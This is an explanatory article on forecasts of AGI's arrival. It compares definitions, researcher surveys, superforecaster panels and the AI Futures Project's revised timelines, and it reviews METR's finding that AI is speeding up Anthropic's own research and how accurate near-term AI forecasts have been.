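# How changing forecasts of AGI's arrival affect the debate over managing its risks

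## What does a forecast of AGI's arrival say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Researchers disagree about how close it is, and some now argue that the best current systems already qualify. Their forecasts of its arrival, known as timelines, have moved, with some reversals, from the second half of this century towards the next few years or decades. These forecasts matter because laws, safety methods and public institutions take years to build, and an earlier arrival would leave less time to build them.

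Much of the argument concerns existential risk, the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The usual fear is that people would lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the researchers and nonprofits who put this fear first as a small group, and many of their premises remain in dispute. A forecast of when AGI will arrive doesn't estimate existential risk, since two people who both expect AGI in 2028 can disagree about whether it will be safe or lethal.

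### How high is the bar?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, calls AGI a family of related concepts. Three definitions in current use show how much these concepts differ.

In the AI Impacts project's surveys of AI researchers, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a very high bar, because HLMI has not arrived if people still do even one kind of work better or for less money. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' combined answer gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. An earlier survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same term for a far less demanding milestone, machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

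*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a second definition. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on ordinary forecasting questions. For this panel, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The definition therefore leaves out physical jobs such as plumbing, and a system can meet it without mastering the hardest tenth of the tasks in each desk job. A system that costs four times as much as the worker it replaces could also qualify, though it would be too expensive to count as HLMI. A footnote to the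 same article instead sets the standard at "top human performance" and gives no limit on cost.

The third milestone is much narrower. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks the "automated coder". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The milestone covers one occupation, and the AI need not beat people at every part of the job. In that April update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, put a 50% chance on the automated coder arriving by mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland put the same chance on mid-2030. As one reader objected, it may be hard to tell when the milestone has been reached, since no company is likely to face that choice.

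The project reserves the word AGI for something stronger, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A headline that presents its automated-coder date as an AGI date confuses two different milestones. Such confusion can affect policy. Sarma and colleagues note that in wargames held in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

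In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the concept of AGI is useful for planning ahead but becomes less useful as AGI gets close. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers on the ground can sensibly plan for the cloud and rope themselves together before they reach it, even though none of them will be able to name the step at which they entered it. Ord thinks this unclear stage has already begun. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that current systems count as AGI, and although Ord would set the bar higher, he grants that the matter is debatable.

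### A probability for every year

Once the definition of AGI is settled, a careful forecast gives the probability, F(t), that AGI arrives by the end of each year t. The median is the year in which F reaches 50%. The 80% interval runs from the year in which F reaches 10% to the year in which it reaches 90%, leaving a 10% chance that AGI arrives earlier and a 10% chance that it arrives later or never. The mode is the single most likely year, the one in which F rises most. Forecasters seldom give an average year, because the possibility that AGI never arrives has no year to include in the average.

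In a symmetrical distribution, such as a bell curve, the mode and the median are the same. AGI forecasts are skewed, with a long right tail, because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but has no latest possible arrival date. The tail doesn't change the mode, but it makes the median later and moves the late end of the 80% interval even further.

A simple model shows one way in which the tail arises. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate the arrival of the automated coder from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's middle estimates in August were an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19:

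months to arrival = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21

That points to about May 2028. If the doubling time is actually two and a half months, half the estimate, the wait shrinks to about 11 months and the date moves to mid-2027. If it is ten months, the wait grows to about 42 months and the date moves to early 2030. A twofold error in either direction therefore brings the date forward by less than a year or pushes it back by nearly two years.

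The starting point is also uncertain. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey in April, while a study by the research group METR found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR itself considered too low. Starting the calculation from 1.2 instead of 2 adds about a year. One of the forecasters, answering a reader on the AI Futures Project's site, said the tail also arises because the group projects slower growth in computing power and the research workforce in later years, which spreads the remaining probability over more time.

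### One distribution, worked through

Ord's main example is a distribution that Kokotajlo published for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo has since revised his figures, but Ord finds the same general shape in nearly every forecast he examines.

Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely single year for such a system to arrive, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would exist by then, so he thought it would probably arrive later. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. Half of the probability therefore fell within about four years, and the next 40% was spread over more than twenty.

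Ord also divides the distribution by US presidential term. The running total in the last column is simple addition.

| Presidential term | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that AGI has arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| Current (to January 2029) | 28% | 28% |
| Next (to January 2033) | 35% | 63% |
| The one after (to January 2037) | 13% | 76% |
| All later terms | 24% | – |

AGI is more likely to arrive in the next term than in any other, but there is a 65% chance that it does not arrive then. A government that prepared only for that term would be unprepared for an earlier arrival, which has a 28% chance, and would miss any opportunities that a later arrival made possible.

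If asked for one number, Kokotajlo might have given his median, "four years". Ord thinks almost everyone would take that to mean between three and five years. But Kokotajlo's distribution included a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a 10% chance of arrival more than 25 years away, and "four years" conveys neither. People also tend to treat the named year as a deadline and consider the forecaster proved wrong once it passes, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should see the median year pass without the event about half the time.

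Some public disagreement about timelines may come from the same habit. Ord forecasts the arrival of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years away to a hundred. On that distribution, the world could change beyond recognition within a few years, but ten to twenty years is likelier. Two people who both accept this forecast could seem to disagree if one keeps stressing the early possibility because the stakes are so high and the other keeps stressing the longer timeline because it is more probable.

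### Forecasts with an "if"

Many published dates for AGI's arrival are conditional, and headlines often omit the condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. Panelists then gave the year in which they expected this agreement, assuming it happens. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

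"Experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out that the 2050 median assumes an outcome to which the median panelist gave an 80% chance. Multiplying the two answers gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The same method puts the unconditional median between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the medians summarise separate answers, and the panelist in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. The range from 2039 to 2065 covers only the central half of the conditional probability, so comparing it directly with Kokotajlo's 80% interval understates the panel's uncertainty. The forecast is also for an agreement among experts, which could come years after the technology itself.

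The AI Futures Project attaches a different condition to its forecasts. Since August its forecasters have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. They admitted that they had been unclear about this before, and that some of them had been assuming one thing while their published notes implied another. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post they urged the industry to pause. This is consistent with their forecast, which describes the course they want the industry to leave and does not predict what will happen regardless of what governments do.

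Conditional forecasts are also weak evidence about what a policy would achieve. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* separates the conditional question (how likely is B if A happens?) from the causal one (would A cause B?). Suppose forecasters expect AGI to arrive later if the great powers sign a treaty on AI. The treaty might cause the delay. But governments might also find such a treaty easier to sign when progress is already slow, in which case much of the delay would have happened without it.

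### Arrival, deployment and wide effects

Even forecasts that give unconditional dates and share a definition of AGI can refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Next, the system is deployed in widely used products or working routines. Finally, productivity, employment or the balance of power between states begins to change measurably and on a large scale. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists the last, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

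People disagree about how long the gaps will be. Factories in the United States took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors. Software spreads faster than motors and wiring, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Adopting a chatbot is a much smaller change than reorganising an economy, so electrification is still a relevant precedent, but ChatGPT's rapid spread makes decades-long gaps a poor default assumption. A sufficiently capable system might also speed up its own deployment.

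The definitions already given describe different stages. An automated coder could exist inside one company without the public knowing. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI has to be on sale. Ord's transformative AI must already have begun to speed up science. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds a "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and which fits none of the three stages. That point, if it exists, could come before any effect that an economist would measure. The stage that matters therefore depends on the decision. Security measures have to be based on what a system can do, because a dangerous ability can cause harm before wide release, while employment policymakers have more time to see what happens to jobs.

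Cost-benefit analysis is one way to get from a forecast to a decision. The analyst lists the options, such as deploying a system now, deploying it in five years or never building it, then adds up the possible gains and losses of each, multiplying each gain or loss by its probability. A timeline supplies some of those probabilities, but the analyst must still judge how much a cured disease is worth and how bad extinction would be. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may still weigh security against innovation differently. A one in a hundred chance of existential catastrophe can outweigh everything else in the sum if the analyst counts the loss as large enough.

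## How have expert estimates moved since 2016?

Most people who forecast AGI, or something close to it, now give an earlier date than forecasters gave in 2016, but their estimates did not all move together. AI researchers answering the largest surveys barely changed their estimate for six years, then moved it twelve years earlier in little more than a year. A much smaller group that regularly publishes AI forecasts moved to later dates in 2025 and back to earlier ones in 2026, most sharply in November.

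### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest record comes from AI Impacts, which has asked researchers much the same questions in four surveys since 2016. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some respondents are given three probabilities and name the year by which machines will reach HLMI with each probability. Others are given three years and estimate the probability that machines will reach it by each one. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that the analysts fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves into one. The published date is the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%, which may not be the year that the middle respondent would name. Both steps involve judgement, so a difference of a year or two between surveys means little.

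| When researchers answered | Researchers | Venues sampled | 50% year for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | about 700 | 2 | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 6 | 2042 | 18 |

The expected wait fell by 27 years between the first survey and the last. Eight of those years passed between the two surveys, and the forecast date moved 19 years earlier. Twelve of those 19 years came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. (VentureBeat gives the 2022 forecast as 2060, while other accounts give 2059.)

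OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023 is probably the best explanation for the jump. AI Impacts called the fourteen months between the two surveys eventful, and reported that forecast dates for its measures of human-level performance moved one to five decades earlier. But the evidence for this explanation is mostly timing, and the sample also changed. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two and had roughly four times as many participants, so some of the twelve-year shift could reflect who answered. The 2024 survey again drew on six venues, and the date still moved another five years earlier, which suggests that opinion really was changing.

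That latest result is already old. Researchers answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio (2026), the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. After removing people whom they had invited by mistake, they analysed 1,580. They suspect that the sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues that supply the addresses. If those researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, a full cross-section of the field would have given a date before 2042. (A separate question, about automating every occupation, produced a date of 2098.)

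The respondents had also seen only the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI began releasing these in September 2024, and they may have contributed to the five-year move. The coding systems that did much to change other forecasters' minds came later, in 2025 and 2026, so they could not have affected the result.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an older poll, in which the median estimate was a 50% chance by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The poll set a far lower bar than the AI Impacts surveys do. The first AI Impacts estimate, 2061, was later than the poll's 50% range, but 2042 falls within it, so researchers now give roughly the same decade for a much harder achievement.

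### The expert panel and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026, about sixteen months after the last AI Impacts respondents answered. The median forecast for AGI was 2050 among its experts and 2047 among its superforecasters. Both dates are conditional on the panel recognising AGI before 2100, and they would be later without that condition.

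Surprisingly, the panel gave a later year than the researchers had given for HLMI, even though it had seen another year of progress and its milestone leaves out physical work. The panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, and its members were predicting a majority opinion, which may lag behind the technology. Neither difference obviously explains the whole gap.

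The panel's estimates have also changed rather little. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. A total of 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

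The median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, moved less steadily. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts it beside those of fourteen other forecasters, most of them well-known researchers, from about 2023 to April 2026. Most of the fifteen forecasts moved earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025 the Metaculus median moved later, as did the forecasts of the forecaster Peter Wildeford, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Only one of the fifteen, Benjamin Todd's, moved earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised a forecast moved it earlier.

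The chart is a rough guide. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting tools, applied one definition to everyone's forecasts (machines can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people) and admits that it fit some of them poorly. It also rounded the forecasts to four dates. The chart's author also says of such swings that a good forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision, because anyone who expects to move to an earlier date should move there now.

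### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The AI Futures Project explains its revisions in more detail than anyone else. Kokotajlo had kept his median for AGI at 2027 since 2022. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and the researcher Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between what AI does on benchmarks and what real work requires. He suspected that slowing gains from pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, had made him more willing to accept it.

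When the project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, its lead author already thought 2028 was a better central estimate, and Lifland's median was 2031. In the scenario, AI overtakes people in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence, a level far above human ability, by early 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". When readers later heard that the group had abandoned 2027, the change was often smaller than it seemed.

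Kokotajlo's median for AGI had still moved to the end of 2029 by August. Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 in July, partly because of corrections to the project's model and partly because a METR experiment had shown that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. By November his forecast was 2035.

AI progress sped up in 2025. METR measures progress by the length of the tasks an AI system can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that this length, at 50% reliability, was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. But he had seen reasonable arguments for much faster progress, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning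 models. This might have produced systems that could handle eight-hour tasks by August, but neither that nor any other very large jump occurred. Forecasters who had allowed for such a jump could therefore move their dates back even though progress had sped up.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed a smaller speed-up from partly automated research. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), retelling a Guardian article, gave the new dates as the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. It also quoted Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, as saying that many people had lengthened their timelines over the past year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was.

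These forecasts soon shortened again. In April 2026 the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. One reason was METR's revised set of tasks, which the group had adopted. FutureSearch's author also credits the rapid progress of Anthropic's models.

By August the forecasters wanted to rely less on task lengths, because nobody knew what length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any length would. They added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift. All three methods pointed to similar dates. The same authors judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* they gave these dates for the automated coder:

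| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median is earlier than the May 2028 date from the simple uplift calculation because his overall forecast combines several methods. These three people work together and share a model. Their early dates for the automated coder's arrival are within five months of one another, but their late dates span forty years.

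### AI that speeds up AI research

Less than three months later, all of the project's forecasters changed their estimates again. On 5 November METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Staff using Anthropic's strongest internal model reported being about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. The benchmark trend is better evidence than the productivity figure, which comes from informal polls and interviews.

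The crucial question was what had caused the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it had lasted. METR's best guess was that about 80% of it came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. If so, a feedback loop may have begun, in which each model helps to build the next one sooner and the next one then does more of the work. ("RSI" in the title stands for recursive self-improvement, the usual name for this loop.)

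Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That fits the arithmetic, since four-fifths of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive of the set, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. The group now judged that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

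Their November forecasts are for a "superhuman AI researcher" rather than the automated coder. This is a system so capable that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have a team of the world's best researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of this before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Both, along with their co-authors, now expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their estimates of the probability of AGI before 2028, as the project defines it, range from 35% to 65%.

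These numbers come from several calculations. In the simplest, progress continues at its recent rate without accelerating further, and the superhuman AI researcher probably arrives by the end of 2027. Extrapolating the productivity gains reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028. The group also reran its full model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, which gave a median arrival date of February 2027. Also requiring the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May moved the date later, because growth is slower in those histories. The group wrote the post in a hurry, said that it might contain errors, and had not worked out why its August model's forecast had missed.

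Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thought many people were belatedly accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

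There is good reason for caution about the November shift. Anthropic removed much of the evidence for the 80% estimate from the public report, including most of what METR had found most convincing, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the point that moved the forecasts. Mother Jones reports that one sceptic thought the report left out too much, and that Cotra also wanted far more concrete evidence.

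The other reason is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. He finds that the length of OpenAI research tasks that AI completes with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. He expects the gap to keep widening. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable records, while METR studied only Anthropic and measured progress on well-specified tasks, so both findings could be correct. The case for 2027 depends on progress on tidy tasks carrying over to messy research, and Naam's evidence is the best public reason to doubt that this will happen quickly.

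### What company leaders expect

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, and in October 2026 that it was two to three years away. Taken literally, his window moved from 2030–2035 to 2028–2029 in ten months. His co-founder Shane Legg was already naming a date around 2028 in 2011 and still gave it even odds in 2023, after most other forecasters had begun to move towards his estimate.

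FutureSearch's chart shows Amodei's published estimate moving later during 2025. But in November 2026 his company, Anthropic, said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" a threshold it has defined for AI's contribution to its progress. At that threshold, AI makes its progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI was contributing much. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already met it.

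In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described an automated AI researcher by March 2028 as an internal goal, not a forecast, and added that the company might completely fail to reach it. A year later OpenAI still had the same date and said that it was making strong progress. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that the leading companies expect that between 2027 and 2028 AI systems will run AI research with no human involved. It adds that people still set the overall direction and approve the most consequential steps.

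A few experts think it is too late to forecast AGI. Henry Papadatos of the French nonprofit SaferAI told the Guardian that the term made sense when AI could only play chess or Go but means less now that systems are fairly general. According to the *Nature* article of February 2026, AGI is already here. If that is right, every date above is a forecast of something beyond AGI.

### Why the dates still lie decades apart

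As of late 2026, the most recent central estimates range from 2027 to beyond 2050. They differ partly because they use different definitions and partly because some are older. Replacing a research team requires less capability than doing every job in the economy more cheaply than people do. The AI Impacts respondents answered before the coding systems of 2025 appeared, and the expert panel answered six months before METR's report, so nobody knows what either group would say now.

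Forecasts also depend on who makes them. Company leaders see models that the public does not, but they have products to sell and investors to persuade. People who make a career of forecasting AGI were probably already inclined to think it was close when they began.

But the groups disagree even when the definition is the same for everyone. In the spring of 2026 the expert panel also forecast METR's task lengths. When the survey opened, the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability took a person an hour and a half. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace AI would reach eight-hour tasks in the autumn of 2027. At a doubling every four months, the recent rate that Pistillo and colleagues cite, it would get there early that year. Yet the median expert gave even odds only by 2030, and the median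 superforecaster by 2028. (These are medians of separate questions, so the comparison is approximate.)

The experts seem to have expected progress to slow after 2026, while the AI Futures Project and Cotra expect it to accelerate as AI takes over more of the research. That disagreement is enough to explain why some forecasts put AGI in this decade and others in the 2040s.

Forecasters also disagree about how much the rest of the economy will speed up when research does. Murray said that enormous inertia in the real world will delay complete social change. Someone could accept all of METR's findings and still expect HLMI in the 2040s, because HLMI requires machines to do physical work more cheaply than people, and writing software twice as fast does not let a company build robots, factories and power stations twice as fast.

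## How far can the estimates be trusted?

Nobody can check a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the predicted date passes. But many forecasters also predict benchmark scores, company revenues and other things that become known within a year or two, and since early 2025 most of them have underestimated the results. That doesn't necessarily mean their AGI dates are too late, because someone can predict next year's test scores well without knowing when machines will do nearly all cognitive work.

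### The near-term record

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026 with predictions by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to expect too much, but only slightly. Anyone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well.

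Todd chose which forecasts to score, and some of them were his own. He had also argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he isn't a neutral judge. But two other sources score forecasts on some of the same topics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* compares its panel's late-2025 forecasts with a result from soon afterwards. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores predictions that 421 volunteers made about a year in advance. The table gives median forecasts, except for Todd's own.

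| Who forecast | What | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 421 volunteers | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| 421 volunteers | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| 421 volunteers | Cybench (hacking-contest tasks), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| 421 volunteers | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
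| Institute's experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Todd | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming result looks especially bad for the experts, who had not expected a score of 33% until the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it before the institute had published their forecasts. But the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 needed to solve just five. One reader pointed out that when the panel answered, the four leading models had each solved one problem and together had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. Still, an earlier study by the institute also found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress, in that case on three other benchmarks.

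The largest miss was in mathematics. The people AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 thought AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, which could take years. If it holds, the forecast was about 28 years too late. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

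These misses are not fully independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, and he often forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so this one misjudgement made his forecasts too slow on several benchmarks. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The 421 volunteers expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Forecasters underestimated how capable AI systems would become and how much money companies would earn from them.

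Company leaders have made the opposite mistake of forecasting too early. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, called it "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. When that year ended, even Kokotajlo's median for AGI was at least four years away. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei said AI was six to 12 months from handling most software engineering from start to finish. The six months ended in July, and in August the AI Futures Project's forecasters still put the automated coder, a somewhat stronger milestone, between late 2027 and early 2030. Amodei's 12 months end in January 2027, so his forecast could still turn out to be late by the amount Todd's rule allows.

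Claims like these are hard to score because they are so open to interpretation. Also in January, the head of Anthropic's coding tool said that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Engineers also decide what to build and check that it works, so his statement may not confirm Amodei's forecast.

*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than has occurred. In February 2026 its authors put actual progress at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, lower than the 70–90% they gave in August, according to Observer. But revenue has grown faster than the scenario predicted. It gave the largest AI company annualised revenue of $38 billion by September 2026, and Anthropic's was around $65 billion by then.

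### From test scores to AGI

About half of the 421 volunteers expected HLMI by 2030. Those who expected it later made slightly more accurate predictions for 2025, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy over one year therefore couldn't show which group was right about HLMI.

One plausible reason, according to Epoch AI, is that people with late timelines don't necessarily expect slow progress on benchmarks. They may simply think that benchmark scores are a weaker guide to how well AI can do real work. This is a central difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades. If both men predict the same scores for next year, the actual scores can't show which of them is right about AGI.

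Benchmarks for AI research are simpler than the research itself. RE-Bench, which METR designed to track the automation of this research, consists of seven machine-learning problems with quick, clear feedback. Real projects can involve millions of lines of code and many pieces of work at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that researchers must cope with ambiguous goals and may wait a long time to learn whether a new method has improved a model. It also cites a small study in which specialists in AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance that six years of AI progress would soon happen in two, while superforecasters gave a median of 8%. Both groups answered before METR's investigation of Anthropic, which might have changed their estimates.

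*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tests AI on tasks closer to ordinary work. It takes more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and uses over 60,000 ratings of AI's results by experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the spring of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will succeed at most such tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030.

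That would be a large change, but it would not be AGI. The study covers only tasks that a language model can do in text, and it counts work of "minimally sufficient quality" as success. Jobs also involve sequences of tasks. If a project needs ten tasks in a row, each with a 90% chance of success, and the failures are independent, the project succeeds only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A system that notices and repairs its own mistakes would do much better, but testing single tasks doesn't measure that ability.

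Whether today's methods can close the gap is also disputed. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, published a survey in which 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Sceptics often cite this figure, which predates the coding systems of 2025 and 2026. Todd lists four sources of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, giving models more time to think, and building software that lets them act as agents. All four were still working in October 2026, which weakens the case for a plateau but doesn't prove the 76% wrong about AGI. Respondents also weren't asked when AGI would arrive, so someone could have agreed with the majority and still expected a new method to produce it within ten years.

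### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts asks some researchers when machines will be able to do every task, which it calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and others when machines will be able to take over every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In the December 2024 survey, however, the date was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

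The survey assigns people to questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views on average. This means the 56-year gap comes from the questions. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers think the different definitions and ways of asking explain part of the gap, but they don't know why it is so large. They also can't say which date is closer to what researchers believe. Perhaps "task" makes people think of short, separate pieces of work, while "occupation" reminds them of surgeons and judges. Many researchers may also have no settled belief and form one on the spot when asked.

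Sarma and colleagues write that the occupation question requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a later date, but the definition requires only that such machines "could be built". Respondents may still have read the question as requiring deployment.

The gap between the dates for occupations and HLMI shrank from about 105 years in 2022 to 69 years in 2023. Both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2024, but the date for occupations moved by 66 years, far more than the better-known date for HLMI.

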